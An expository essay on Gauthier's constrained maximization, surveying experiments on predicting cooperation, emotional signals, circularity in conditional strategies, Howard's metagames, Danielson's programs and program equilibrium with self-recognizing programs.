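Gauthier's *p* concerns two people who recognize each other, whereas the experiments record one person's guesses about another. The running payoffs make it easy to connect the two. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the partner 2, whatever the partner does. Let *h* be the chance that a constrained maximizer expects cooperation from another constrained maximizer, and *f* the chance that she expects it from a straightforward one. When two constrained maximizers meet, each pays 1 with chance *h* and receives 2 with chance *h*, so each averages 1 + *h*. This already includes the cases where only one of them cooperates. The rest of the calculation goes as before, and constraint pays when

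*h*/*f* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If cooperators in the experiments stand for constrained maximizers and defectors for straightforward ones, *h*/*f* must be below the odds ratio, because a ratio of probabilities is smaller than the corresponding odds ratio whenever predictions are better than chance. Even if *h*/*f* were close to the combined odds ratio of 2.19, constraint would be the better strategy only in a population where more than 84% of people were constrained. With the combined figure of 1.99, it would not be the better strategy in any population, since the threshold for *h*/*f* never falls below 2.

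The true ratio is probably well below the ceiling. Suppose players expect cooperation from half of defectors (*f* = 0.5). An odds ratio of 2.19 means that they expect it from about 69% of cooperators (*h* ≈ 0.69), which gives a ratio of only 1.4. If they expect cooperation from more than half of defectors, the ratio cannot reach 2, because *h* cannot exceed 1. Sparks and colleagues report that their players expected too much cooperation, which suggests that *f* was not small.

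The figures in Manson and colleagues allow a direct calculation. They imply that players expected cooperation from 79 of 136 cooperators and 40 of 70 defectors, or 58% and 57%, for a ratio of 1.02. For the television audience, a gap of 7 percentage points would give a ratio above 2 only if *f* were below 7%. (This treats an average estimate as if it were a chance of cooperating. An observer who acted only on very high estimates might do better.)

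So strangers who have talked for half an hour or less do not seem to read one another well enough for constraint to benefit them. But the comparison is loose, mainly because the experiments classify people by what they did, while Gauthier's formula classifies them by disposition. A constrained maximizer who expects her partner to defect will defect, and so be counted as a defector. Someone who always cooperates is counted as a cooperator but is not a constrained maximizer, who would refuse to cooperate with known defectors. People may therefore read dispositions better, or worse, than they predict acts.

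The cooperators in these experiments may not have been cooperating conditionally. In *A Public Dilemma* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2006), another article on a televised dilemma, players cooperated 40% of the time. A player's own promise predicted their choice well, but the opponent's characteristics and promise made no difference to it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that players were trying to cooperate only with cooperators. The students who had only made small talk did tend to cooperate with people they expected to cooperate, but they may have formed that expectation afterwards to suit their choice.

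Following earlier work, Sparks and colleagues also excluded players who openly promised to defect. Partners always believed these players, so including them would have raised the measured accuracy. Someone who announces an intention to defect is no threat to a constrained maximizer, and such people lower *q* in Gauthier's formula.

People may also use their skill more selectively than an odds ratio suggests. Sparks and colleagues found some evidence that players were more confident when they were right. A wary agent could cooperate only when she was very confident, giving up many good partners to avoid most of the bad ones, and under the formula she would benefit from this. She could also choose whom to deal with. The relevant *r* is the share of constrained maximizers among the people she meets, which may be much higher than their share of the population if cooperators can seek one another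 out. Sparks and colleagues did not let their players refuse a game.

Rose has also had years to observe Bill, far longer than the minutes the students had. There is little evidence on whether longer acquaintance improves predictions, though we might expect it to help a good deal. The few players in Brosig's experiment who already knew each other predicted perfectly. In the first Guelph experiment, acquainted players were right 70% of the time, below the 74.5% expected by chance. Friends may know each other's characters better, but they may also be better at deceiving each other.

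Some of the looseness works against Gauthier. In the second and third Guelph experiments, a lone defector got $4, mutual cooperators $2.25 each, mutual defectors $1.50 each, and a lone cooperator nothing. These payoffs make exploitation more tempting and cooperation less rewarding, which raises the ratio required by Gauthier's formula to 5.3 when half the population is constrained and to 3.3 when nearly everyone is. Students at the same university may also well meet again, so even players who were told that their decisions would stay secret may have behaved as though their reputations were at stake.

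People in these experiments cooperated far more often than their ability to predict their partners' choices can justify. After small talk, two thirds of choices were cooperative, but the players could not tell who would cooperate, so an accurate reading of their partners was not what led them to cooperate.

### Emotions as signs

People can read intentions more accurately than this only if those intentions have visible signs. Gauthier expected cooperators to become better judges of others and to make their own dispositions easier to identify. But an egoist would also like to show a sign that helps cooperators find one another, so that he can then defect.

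The economist Robert Frank, one of the 1993 experimenters, thought that emotions might solve this problem. Manson and colleagues call his idea the Frank–Hirshleifer model, because the economist Jack Hirshleifer developed a similar one. Feelings such as sympathy and gratitude move people to be generous even when it does not benefit them. These feelings also produce visible expressions, which an egoist without the feelings would find hard to fake. If Bill is grateful to Rose, his gratitude will bring him to her fields next week, and it shows in his face today.

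Rosas (2013), in *Rationality and Deceit*, describes a second role that Frank gave to emotions. Frank held that people are imperfectly rational and give too much weight to immediate rewards, so they may fail to cooperate even when cooperation would serve them better in the long run. Moral emotions correct for this by making betrayal unattractive at the moment of temptation.

Some evidence suggests that people's intentions have visible signs. Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt found that players who smiled more while promising to cooperate were more likely to cooperate than players who showed contempt. David DeSteno and colleagues found that a combination of four gestures was associated with less generous play: crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the hands and touching the face. When a robot made these gestures, people expected it to be less generous too. But when Manson and colleagues counted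 the same gestures in the small-talk conversations from their study, the gestures predicted neither who would defect nor whom others would expect to defect.

Another of their results is more worrying for Frank. In one analysis, which controlled for the guessers' own choices, partners expected more cooperation from players who scored higher on a questionnaire measure of callousness and manipulativeness. Manson and colleagues connect this with the view that psychopathy includes a convincing charm. If they are right, the people with the least of the relevant feelings may be among the best at displaying them.

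Faking need not remain hard, either. If most people trust a certain expression, defectors who learn or inherit an easy way to produce it will prosper, and the ability will spread. Making the expression difficult only delays this. Manson and colleagues think that an arms race between deceivers and sceptical observers might instead produce frequent cooperation with occasional exploitation. The biologist Richard Alexander, whose theory Rosas discusses, held that natural selection has made people deceive themselves about their own good nature so that they don't give themselves away. A self-deceiver would show real warmth while making a promise and still break it later, so Rose could read Bill's feelings perfectly and be wrong about what he will do next week.

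Gauthier gave two reasons to doubt that pretending to be a cooperator is better than being one. Other people may be too good at detecting pretence, or keeping it up may be too much of a strain. Rosas replies that people read minds imperfectly, so deceit is rational for agents who care nothing for others, and concludes that cooperation needs people who value fairness for its own sake. Such people would have no motive to deceive, but Rose still can't tell from this whether Bill is one of them.

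### The secret handshake

Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, studied games with more than one *evolutionarily stable strategy*, which is a strategy that rare alternatives cannot displace once nearly everyone follows it. A population may be stuck with a stable strategy that gives lower payoffs than another. Robson imagined a mutant with a "secret handshake", a signal that does not reduce the sender's payoff. The mutant plays the better strategy against those who give the same signal and the old one against those who do not. It spreads because it does no worse than anyone else against the old population and does better against its own kind.

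The Assurance Game fits this description. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and a lone defector gets 2. Mutual defection gives each player 1, so a population of defectors is stable, but mutants with the handshake can invade it by cooperating with one another for 3. A mimic that gives the handshake and then defects gets only 2 against a handshaker, when it could have had 3 by cooperating. Imitation therefore brings no advantage, and the handshakers keep their gains.

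The Prisoner's Dilemma begins the same way. Defectors get 1 from everyone, while handshakers get 1 from defectors and 2 from one another. But here a mimic gets 3 from each handshaker and 1 from everyone else, while a handshaker gets 0 from mimics. The mimic therefore does better than a handshaker against both handshakers and mimics, and equally well against ordinary defectors. Mimics replace handshakers until hardly any cooperators remain and the handshake no longer indicates cooperation. Another mutant with a new signal could start the process again, and new mimics could end it.

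The handshake works at first because only cooperators know it. They recognize one another and no one exploits them, so *q* in Gauthier's condition is zero and constraint is the better policy however rare they are. Once every egoist can copy the signal, *q* rises to equal *p*. The ratio *p*/*q* is then 1, which is too low to meet the condition even if nearly everyone is constrained.

A sign can resist imitation if faking it lowers an egoist's payoff enough. Suppose that nearly everyone is constrained and recognizes the sign without fail. An honest cooperator gets 2, and an egoist who fakes the sign gets 3 minus whatever he loses by faking it. That loss must be more than 1, the whole of what he gains by exploiting a cooperator. It must also fall on the egoist alone, since a handshake that tires everyone equally gives honest people no advantage. Frank's emotions would meet this requirement if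 pretending to a feeling were much harder than having it, and if that remained true while every egoist in the population had something to gain from practising.

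## Why can "I will cooperate if you will" fail to settle what anyone does?

Suppose Bill and Rose are both constrained maximizers who can read each other perfectly and always keep to their dispositions. Gauthier's formula implies that they will always cooperate, because it assumes that two constrained maximizers who recognize each other will do so. But under her rule, Rose cooperates with Bill if she expects him to cooperate, not just because he is constrained, and what he does depends on what he expects of her.

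### Two predictions that wait for each other

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier has the constrained maximizer estimate how likely others are to cooperate. She then works out what she can expect from cooperating and compares it with what she would get if nobody cooperated. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, reduces this to a simple rule for two players, which is to cooperate exactly when the first amount is larger. If Rose thinks there is a chance *x* that Bill will cooperate, cooperating brings her 2*x* on average, while mutual defection brings her 1. She therefore cooperates if *x* is above ½. (Defecting would bring her 1 + 2*x*, which is always more than 2*x*. She is constrained because she leaves this option out of the comparison.)

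Gauthier says that a constrained maximizer may expect others with the same disposition to cooperate with her. Richmond Campbell, in a 1988 review of Gauthier's book, and Holly Smith, in *Deriving Morality from Rationality* (1991), were among those who pointed out that this does not follow. As Mintoff sets out the problem, Rose knows that Bill will cooperate if and only if he expects her to, and Bill knows the same about Rose. Neither can tell from this what the other expects. To predict what Bill will do, Rose has to know what he predicts about her, and if he predicts well, his prediction depends on the decision she is still trying to make.

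Two outcomes are consistent with everything that two conditional cooperators know about each other. If each is confident that the other will cooperate, both cooperate, and if each is confident that the other will defect, both defect. Their expectations turn out to be right in either case. They already know all there is to know about each other's payoffs and character, so there is nothing more to learn about these that would settle which outcome occurs. Both outcomes would remain possible even if they had the common knowledge that Heath asked for, of how well each can detect the other's disposition.

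Sobel's *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (1993) contains a three-person example of the same dependence. Row and Column are constrained maximizers, and the third player will defect whatever they do. Row gets 3 if he and Column cooperate and 2 if all three defect, so he cooperates if he expects Column to. But if Row were going to defect, Column would get only 1 by cooperating alone, so she would defect too. The rule keeps them both cooperating if they already expect cooperation from each other, and both defecting if they expect defection.

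### Which outcomes are consistent?

The problem is clearer if we leave out estimates and treat each strategy as a function that takes the other player's act and returns one's own. With two possible acts, there are only four such functions: always cooperate, always defect, imitate the other player, and do the opposite. Constrained maximizers who predict with certainty are imitators, because *x* is then either 1 or 0.

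A pair of acts is *consistent* if each player's act is what their strategy returns, given the other player's act. The table lists the consistent pairs for every combination of strategies. C means cooperation, D means defection, and Bill's act comes first.

| | Rose always cooperates | Rose always defects | Rose imitates | Rose does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bill always cooperates** | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D |
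| **Bill always defects** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, C |
| **Bill imitates** | C, C | D, D | C, C or D, D | None |
| **Bill does the opposite** | D, C | C, D | None | C, D or D, C |

Twelve of the sixteen pairs of strategies have exactly one consistent outcome. In the other four, both strategies are conditional. An outcome is consistent if Rose's response to Bill's act leads Bill to choose that same act. If either strategy is unconditional, exactly one of Bill's acts meets this test. If both are conditional, Bill's response to Rose's response is either always his original act, which gives two consistent outcomes, or always the other act, which gives none.

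### No answer, two answers and no end

If one player promises to copy the other's move and the other promises to do the opposite of the first, no pair of moves can fulfil both promises, even if both players predict accurately. At least one of them must either break their promise or act on a wrong prediction.

Two imitators have the reverse problem, because they have two consistent outcomes. Two players who each do the opposite of the other also have two, but in either outcome one player gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

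A separate problem is that the computation may never end, however many consistent outcomes there are. Suppose Bill and Rose each submit a program that runs the other's program to find out what it will do. Bill's program runs Rose's, which runs a copy of Bill's, which runs a copy of Rose's, and so on. If each program is meant to imitate the other, they never reach either of their consistent outcomes. The same happens if each program runs the other until it finishes and then cooperates whatever the result. Mutual cooperation is then the only consistent outcome, but neither program gets far enough to cooperate.

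Philosophers have not always distinguished these failures. MacIntosh says that cooperating if and only if the other cooperates would be a "vicious dependence", with each agent waiting endlessly for the other's decision. Campbell's *circularity problem*, as MacIntosh describes it, is that nothing will ever trigger cooperation. Both descriptions suggest a process that never finishes. Mintoff also says it is as if each agent were waiting for the other to move, but he argues that what the agents know is compatible with more than one outcome.

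The difference matters because agents who never reach a decision still do something. If Bill and Rose are still thinking when time for the exchange runs out, each has kept a cap, which counts as defection. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's story of the two prisoners, a prisoner who wants to confess must leave a note with the jailer before morning. If both prisoners reason in circles all night, they leave no note and so have stayed silent, which counts as cooperation. The same unfinished reasoning therefore produces mutual defection in one story and mutual cooperation in the other, depending only on what happens when nobody acts.

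### Is the circle harmless?

Two imitators can keep their promises by both cooperating or by both defecting. They both do better if they cooperate, but their promises don't determine which they will do.

Sen made a similar assumption about the Assurance Game, in which each player likes mutual cooperation best. He thought common knowledge of the players' preferences and rationality would assure them of each other's cooperation. Macintosh disagrees about cases where they have to act in secret. Each player will cooperate if he thinks the other will, but knowing this about each other does not give either of them a reason to think the other will cooperate.

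A player with no idea what the other will do might treat the two possibilities as equally likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia applies this rule to the stag hunt, a game of the same type as Sen's. Two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. At even chances, hunting stag is worth 2 on average and hunting hare 3. So both hunters go after hare, although both would have preferred to hunt the stag together.

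Bill and Rose do no better with this rule. If Rose gives Bill an even chance of cooperating, she expects 1 from cooperating herself, no more than she would get from mutual defection, so she defects. If each of them valued the other's cap at 3 instead of 2, she would expect 1.5 and cooperate. But the even-chance estimate cannot be right in either case, because once Rose realizes that Bill is reasoning as she is, she should be certain that he will reach the same conclusion. That certainty confirms whichever choice her arbitrary starting estimate led to, so when they value the caps at 2, they both defect.

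The Stanford Encyclopedia also considers the *maximin* rule, which is to choose the act whose worst result is best. The worst result of cooperating is 0 and the worst result of defecting is 1, so following this rule also means defecting. It is a poor rule here, as the encyclopedia says of the stag hunt, because it makes more sense against an opponent who is trying to keep one's score down. Rose may be happy for Bill to do well.

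A better rule would tell each player to expect the consistent outcome that is best for both. If Bill and Rose both follow this rule, and each knows that the other does, each has good reason to expect cooperation, so both will hand over their caps. People might well think this way without being told to. A short conversation could also establish that expectation, since two committed imitators have nothing to gain by misleading each other. The circle is therefore much less serious than Campbell's phrase suggests, at least for agents who can talk or who share habits of thought.

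But their expectation comes from the shared rule, which is not part of "I will cooperate if you will". Two agents could both mean that sentence, and know that they both mean it, without sharing such a rule. The rule also doesn't help two players who each do the opposite of the other, because neither of their consistent outcomes is best for both.

Two imitators would not face this difficulty if one of them acted openly. Bill could hand over his cap, and Rose would then have to hand over hers. Macintosh makes this point about the Assurance Game, where a player who cooperates in public makes the other want to cooperate too.

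### Campbell's way out

Campbell looked for a property that Bill could observe in Rose before working out what she would do. One property he suggested was a readiness to return cooperation when moving second in a Prisoner's Dilemma played in turns. On this proposal, constrained maximizers have this readiness and cooperate with exactly those people they believe share it. If Bill and Rose each see it in the other, both cooperate without first having to predict the other's act.

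Mintoff objects that being "ready" to cooperate may not be enough, because Gauthier's original constrained maximizers were ready to cooperate and still kept each other waiting. Campbell's rule could instead require that the other person actually *would* return cooperation when moving second. Mintoff cites Smith for the problem with this version, which is that a person can be trustworthy without being trusting. If Bill had already helped Rose, she would certainly help him in return, but when they have to choose at the same time, she defects because she is afraid that he will exploit her. Bill knows all this, but Campbell's rule still tells him to cooperate because Rose has the required property, and he ends up with nothing. Gauthier's constrained maximizer was never supposed to cooperate with someone she expected to defect.

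To avoid this, Bill would have to know both that he can trust Rose and that she trusts him. He could require her to be a constrained maximizer in the full sense, someone who cooperates with all and only constrained maximizers. Two such people would cooperate, and the untrusting Rose would not qualify. Mintoff objects that this definition uses the term it is supposed to define. This circularity can be harmless when we already understand the term. We can say that red things are those that look red to normal observers in normal conditions, because most people know what red looks like. Nobody has a comparable grasp of constrained maximization, so Bill would still need some other way to tell who is a constrained maximizer.

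### Howard's levels

Nigel Howard, who the Stanford Encyclopedia says was probably the first to study such strategies systematically, avoided the circle by restricting what a strategy can depend on. He arranged games in levels. The first level is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, in which Bill and Rose each choose an act. At the second level, one of them, say Bill, chooses one of the four functions in the table above, while Rose still chooses an act. At the third level, Rose also chooses a function, which assigns one of two acts to each of Bill's four strategies, so she has sixteen functions to choose from. Howard called games built this way *metagames*, and the construction can continue indefinitely.

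A strategy can depend only on strategies from the level below, so no two strategies depend on each other. At the third level, Rose's strategy and Bill's strategy together determine her act, and then her act and Bill's strategy determine his act. Every pair of strategies therefore has exactly one outcome.

The second level does not yet make cooperation stable. If Bill imitates, Rose's best act is to cooperate. But if she is going to cooperate, he can get 3 by switching to defecting unconditionally, and her act will not change in response. The only equilibrium is for Rose to defect and Bill to defect whatever she does.

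At the third level, Rose's act can change when Bill's strategy does. In the equilibrium that interests Howard, Bill imitates, and Rose cooperates if Bill imitates but defects against his other three strategies. She therefore cooperates, he copies her, and they get 2 each. Bill cannot gain by switching:

- If he cooperates unconditionally, Rose defects and he gets 0.
- If he defects unconditionally, they both defect and he gets 1.
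- If he does the opposite of what Rose does, she defects, so he cooperates and gets 0.

Rose cannot gain either, because if she defected against an imitator, he would defect too and she would get 1 instead of 2. Her strategy amounts to that of Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, who cooperates only when doing so will change what the other player does.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium at this level. If Rose defects against all four of Bill's strategies, he can do no better than to defect unconditionally, and she can then do no better than to defect. But this equilibrium is less convincing than the cooperative one, because it commits Rose to defecting even against an imitator, which would lower her payoff by 1. Cooperating only with an imitator is her best response to each of Bill's strategies, so she has no reason to prefer any of her fifteen other strategies. If Bill knows that she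 is rational and can see his strategy, he should expect her to cooperate if he imitates, so he should imitate. Howard's players therefore have a reason to expect cooperation that two imitators lack.

### Who imitates, and why keep to it?

This reason depends on giving Bill and Rose different roles. If both imitate, there are again two consistent outcomes. If both try to reward only imitation, Howard's rules do not determine the outcome, because Rose's strategy covers only the four strategies Bill had at the second level, and his new one is not among them. If each defects against anyone who does not imitate, both defect, since neither is imitating.

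The Stanford Encyclopedia asks how the players should decide which of them imitates and at what level they play. Going to a higher level does not answer this, because every level from the third upwards has an equilibrium with mutual cooperation. Bill and Rose would get 2 each in either role, so they might be happy to toss a coin, but the coin has to assign the third-level roles. The encyclopedia describes a game in which each player prepares an opening move and a plan for replying, and a referee then decides by lot who goes first. If both players plan to open with cooperation and to imitate when going second, they get 2 each. A player who instead plans to defect when going second gets 2 half the time and 3 the other half, for an average of 2.5. The other player's opening move does not depend on this plan, so nothing deters the defection, and the only equilibrium is for both players to defect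 in either position.

At the third level Rose does respond to Bill's plan, but he still has to carry it out. If he acts after her, he gets 3 by keeping his cap once she has handed hers over. This is the compliance problem again, and the imitator faces it. Rose is not tempted to defect as long as her defection would make Bill defect. But if they act at the same time and Bill relies on a prediction, she may be tempted too, because once he has made his prediction, she gains by keeping her cap whatever he predicted. The choice between carrying out a strategy and ignoring it then has the same payoffs as the original dilemma, with ignoring it as defection.

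Howard's 1976 article on metagames calls the solution descriptive, not normative. The solution can explain why cooperation is stable among players who have conditional strategies, but it does not show that anyone ought to adopt such a strategy or stick to it afterwards.

The Stanford Encyclopedia finds conditional strategies more convincing when the question is how to design an agent that will do well against many kinds of opponent. The strategy is then an algorithm that makes the agent the kind of player it is, rather than an intention it might abandon when the time comes. Danielson studies the dilemma this way, using programs that can read and run one another. He does not confine them to Howard's levels, so a program may meet an exact copy of itself without anyone having to decide which should imitate the other. But without the levels, nothing in the rules prevents two programs from running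 each other forever.

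## Does it help to respond to what the other agent is rather than to what it does?

Bill can escape the circle if he bases his choice on something about Rose that is in place before either of them acts and is good evidence that she will cooperate with him. Campbell proposed her readiness to return cooperation, but this was not good enough evidence. Other writers have tried her preferences, her responses in tests and the text of her program.

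### Preferences about other agents' preferences

An agent who wants to cooperate with suitable partners needs the right preferences, and the simplest changes don't work. Macintosh considers an "other-regarding" ordering, also from Sen, in which an agent prefers to cooperate whatever the other does. With these preferences, Bill would give his cap to any defector. Assurance Game preferences protect him from known defectors, but they are not enough when he and Rose choose in secret. Both orderings rank only pairs of acts, whereas Macintosh's own ordering also takes account of what kind of agent the partner is.

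MacIntosh sets it out in five parts in *Preference's Progress*. From most to least preferred, the agent wants:

1. to defect against anyone it knows did, will or likely will defect, anyone who cooperates unconditionally, and anyone who defects unconditionally;
2. mutual cooperation;
3. to cooperate with agents disposed to choose as if their own first two preferences were 1 and 2, unless they are known or likely defectors;
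4. to defect while such an agent cooperates;
5. to cooperate while the other defects.

Suppose Bill and Rose both have these preferences, know this about each other, and choose in secret. Rose's dispositions are conditional, and Bill has no evidence that she is likely to defect, so preference 1 gives him no reason to defect. Cooperating satisfies preference 3, whereas defecting can satisfy only preference 4, so he has sufficient reason to cooperate. Rose has the same reason, so his cooperation will probably also help bring about mutual cooperation, which he ranks second.

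MacIntosh claims that this ordering avoids three kinds of circularity, one of which is in how the preferences are defined. If each agent preferred to cooperate provided that the other preferred to cooperate, neither would yet have a definite preference. Preference 3 refers only to preferences 1 and 2, which do not refer back to it.

Bill doesn't have to wait for Rose to acquire the preferences before he does, because acquiring them never makes him worse off. He still gets 1 with unconditional defectors and 3 with unconditional cooperators, and he now gets 2 instead of 1 with agents who have changed in the same way.

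The last concerns action. MacIntosh grants that Bill predicts Rose's cooperation and changed his preferences hoping to bring it about. But MacIntosh says Bill hands over his cap because of what Rose prefers, not because of what she will do.

This last claim is the weakest, because under preference 1, Bill defects against anyone who "likely will" defect. So he has to consider how likely Rose is to defect, and she will defect if she thinks he is likely to. Like two imitators, they may both cooperate or both defect, depending on what each expects of the other.

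MacIntosh included the clause for a different reason. Just before choosing, Bill might learn that Rose is not going to act on her preferences, perhaps because she is confused or someone has stopped her. Without the clause, he would have no reason to protect himself. Limiting the clause to mistakes and interference would give him this protection without the circularity, because he can find out whether someone has locked Rose in her barn without asking what she expects of him. But the clause as written also covers the case where Rose will defect only because she is afraid that Bill will.

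Even so, MacIntosh's agents are better placed to cooperate than Gauthier's. A constrained maximizer defects if she gives her partner an even chance of cooperating. MacIntosh's agent defects against a suitable partner only if it knows that the partner is likely to defect, and an even chance hardly counts as likely. Two such agents with no evidence either way will therefore cooperate, and if each realizes that the other has no such evidence, each can expect cooperation. They cooperate more because of this presumption in favour of cooperating than because they look at preferences instead of acts.

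But the presumption comes from preference 3, and Bill checks only whether Rose would choose as if she had the first two preferences. Suppose she has those two, but the outcome she ranks third is the one where she defects and Bill cooperates. Her preferences toward Bill are then those of a player in the Assurance Game, and she has no particular reason to cooperate in secret. She still fits his description of a suitable partner, so he may cooperate and lose his cap. Bill would be safer cooperating only with agents who had all five preferences, but preference 3 would then refer to itself, and it would be unclear how anyone could check for it.

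MacIntosh does not require the partner to have preferences. A machine that follows rules will do if its rules lead it to choose as if it had the first two preferences. But he also imagines agents who cooperate only with those who have changed their dispositions, and who defect against those who have changed only their preferences. To gain their cooperation, Bill would have to change his dispositions, as they did. MacIntosh says that agents might have to coordinate on a kind of "behaviour-selecting gadget", and that it matters little which one they choose as long as their choices fit together.

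### Testing how an agent responds

In *Artificial Morality*, the philosopher Peter Danielson (1992) studied conditional cooperation by writing agents as computer programs and entering them in tournaments of the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, explains that the programs were written in Prolog, a language based on logical rules, and could recognize one another's strategies. Danielson thought that cooperation in repeated games was only a form of selfishness, so he wanted to know which agents would do well in single encounters.

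Danielson asked why Gauthier's constrained maximizer, or *conditional cooperator*, should cooperate with agents who would have cooperated anyway. His *reciprocal cooperator* cooperates only with those whose cooperation depends on its own, and defects against everyone else. Philipps compares two merchants. The conditional one charges every paying customer a fair price, while the reciprocal one charges a fair price only to customers who bargain for it.

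The table shows what the agent in each row gets from the agent in each column if they know each other's rules and if agents of the same conditional kind manage to cooperate:

| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
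| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The reciprocal cooperator does at least as well as the conditional cooperator against every opponent, and better against unconditional cooperators. This difference can decide whether defectors prosper. In a population of 40% unconditional cooperators, 30% defectors and 30% conditional cooperators, defectors average 1.8 and conditional cooperators 1.7, because defectors gain more from the unconditional cooperators. If reciprocal cooperators replace the conditional ones, they average 2.1 and defectors still average 1.8. Defectors do better than conditional cooperators whenever unconditional cooperators outnumber conditional ones, but they never do better than reciprocal cooperators.

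Danielson used an evolutionary argument of this kind to defend his agent. Conditional cooperators support unconditional cooperators, and so indirectly support the defectors who prey on those unconditional cooperators. Reciprocal cooperators drive the unconditional cooperators out, so the defectors lose their victims and disappear too. Ten years later, *Competition among cooperators* (Danielson, 2002) again described reciprocal cooperators exploiting and supplanting more tolerant ones.

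Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster". Philipps compares the reciprocal cooperator to a farmer in one of Gauthier's examples, who kills all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. He finds this reasoning much less attractive when applied to people, where it would mean getting rid of careless people so that profiteers had nobody to cheat. Philipps concludes that the attempt to derive morality from rationality fails.

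Danielson shows that exploiting unconditional cooperators can make a population more resistant to defectors, but his argument gives the exploited cooperators no reason to accept this, since they have done nothing wrong. Gauthier is not in a strong position to object, however, because he judges dispositions by their advantage to the agent, and by that standard the reciprocal cooperator's disposition is better wherever unconditional cooperators exist. MacIntosh's agents make the same choice, since their strongest preference includes defecting against unconditional cooperators.

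Exploitation also makes partners harder to recognize. Among cooperators, a conditional cooperator behaves exactly like an unconditional one, so to win over a reciprocal cooperator it has to show that it would be willing to defect. Philipps makes the related point that bargaining takes time, and cites Max Weber's view that American department stores helped modern capitalism by offering goods at fixed low prices, which customers could rely on without haggling.

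A program could try to tell the two kinds apart by running its partner's program against a dummy that always cooperates and then against one that always defects. The dummies don't run anything themselves, so two programs that test each other this way will not loop forever. A partner that cooperates with both dummies is unconditional, and one that cooperates only with the first is conditional.

But the test fails to recognize reciprocal cooperators, because they defect against both dummies and so look like unconditional defectors. Two reciprocal cooperators that rely on it will defect against each other. A conditional cooperator that relies on it will defect against a reciprocal cooperator. The reciprocal cooperator will get 0, because it will cooperate in return for the conditional behaviour it observed. To get the payoffs in the table, a program would have to find out how a reciprocal cooperator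 treats that program rather than a dummy. If each program runs the other to find this out, they may loop forever after all.

When a reciprocal cooperator meets a conditional cooperator, knowing each other's rules is enough for them to cooperate. The reciprocal cooperator responds to the other's rule by cooperating, and the conditional cooperator responds to that act by cooperating too. Two reciprocal cooperators, however, each want a partner that responds to acts, but both respond to rules instead. Philipps says that neither can safely cooperate first, because the other would exploit it.

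His remedy is that two players cooperate by default if they follow the same rule and that rule does not settle what they should do. When this default applies, the players no longer have to predict or test each other, but they have to establish that their rules are the same. Danielson had already proposed a more restricted version.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

Programs can recognize an opponent's type by comparing its text with their own. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), J. V. Howard (not Nigel Howard, who invented metagames) imagined a tournament between masked players. Each player receives the text of its opponent's program but cannot tell which individual it is facing, so it can recognize types of player without knowing anyone's history. Howard credits the idea to Ken Binmore, who suggested studying players with numbers on their foreheads that encode their programs.

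Howard first considers a program that predicts its opponent's move by running the opponent's program, which leads to an infinite regress if the opponent does the same. He then proposes a program called MIRROR, which cooperates if its opponent's program is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In a tournament with five copies of MIRROR and five unconditional defectors, each player meets the other nine once. Each defector scores 1 against every opponent, for a total of 9. Each copy of MIRROR scores 2 against each of the four other copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

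R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article, which Howard learned of only when his own was about to go to print. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz made such programs part of a general theory. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalizing it further.

### How a program can contain its own text

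To recognize a copy of itself, a program needs something to compare its opponent's text with. It can't simply contain a complete copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another complete copy, and so on without end. But it can contain enough text to rebuild itself. Here is an example in English:

> Write out the words quoted at the end, then write them out again in quotation marks. If the result matches the other player's program exactly, cooperate. Otherwise defect. "Write out the words quoted at the end, then write them out again in quotation marks. If the result matches the other player's program exactly, cooperate. Otherwise defect."

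The program consists of three sentences of instructions followed by the same sentences in quotation marks. Anyone who follows the instructions writes out the three sentences without quotation marks and then again with them, which reproduces the whole program. The quoted part doesn't need to contain another quotation, because the program uses it twice, once to rebuild the instructions and once to rebuild the quotation.

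Howard's version in BASIC has 37 lines. Eighteen contain instructions, eighteen repeat them as data, and the last marks the end. Programmers call a program that reproduces its own text a *quine*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. A program doesn't need this trick if it can read its own file or if the rules of the game supply it with its own text.

The comparison always ends, because both texts are finite and neither program has to run the other. It also avoids the circularity, since whether two texts match doesn't depend on what either program will do. Mintoff found that the circular definition of a constrained maximizer lacked an independent way of recognizing a partner, and comparing the texts letter by letter gives Bill one. The same method solves the problem with MacIntosh's third preference, because a rule can refer to the whole of itself if checking for it only means comparing texts.

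### Why neither player gains by switching

In a *program game*, the players of an ordinary game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma submit programs instead of choosing acts. Each program receives the other's text and returns an act, and the players get the payoffs for the resulting pair of acts. If *B* is Bill's program and *R* is Rose's, the outcome is the pair *B*(*R*), *R*(*B*), where *B*(*R*) is the act that *B* returns when it receives the text of *R*. The rules must also ensure that every program gives an answer, which Howard does by limiting the time or the number of steps.

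A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of acts. It is a pair of programs such that neither player can gain by changing their own program while the other player's stays the same.

Suppose Bill and Rose both submit the program above. The texts match, so both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If Bill submits any other text, Rose's program defects. Bill then gets 1 if his program defects and 0 if it cooperates. He cannot gain by switching, and neither can Rose, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

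Defection still dominates cooperation in the original game, but Bill can no longer change his act while leaving Rose's the same. Rose's program cooperates if he submits the matching text and defects if he submits anything else. The probability that it cooperates therefore differs by 1 between the two cases, well above the ½ that makes cooperation the better choice in the running example. The equilibrium also depends on both programs running exactly as submitted. The rules of the game guarantee this by assumption, so the compliance problem doesn't arise.

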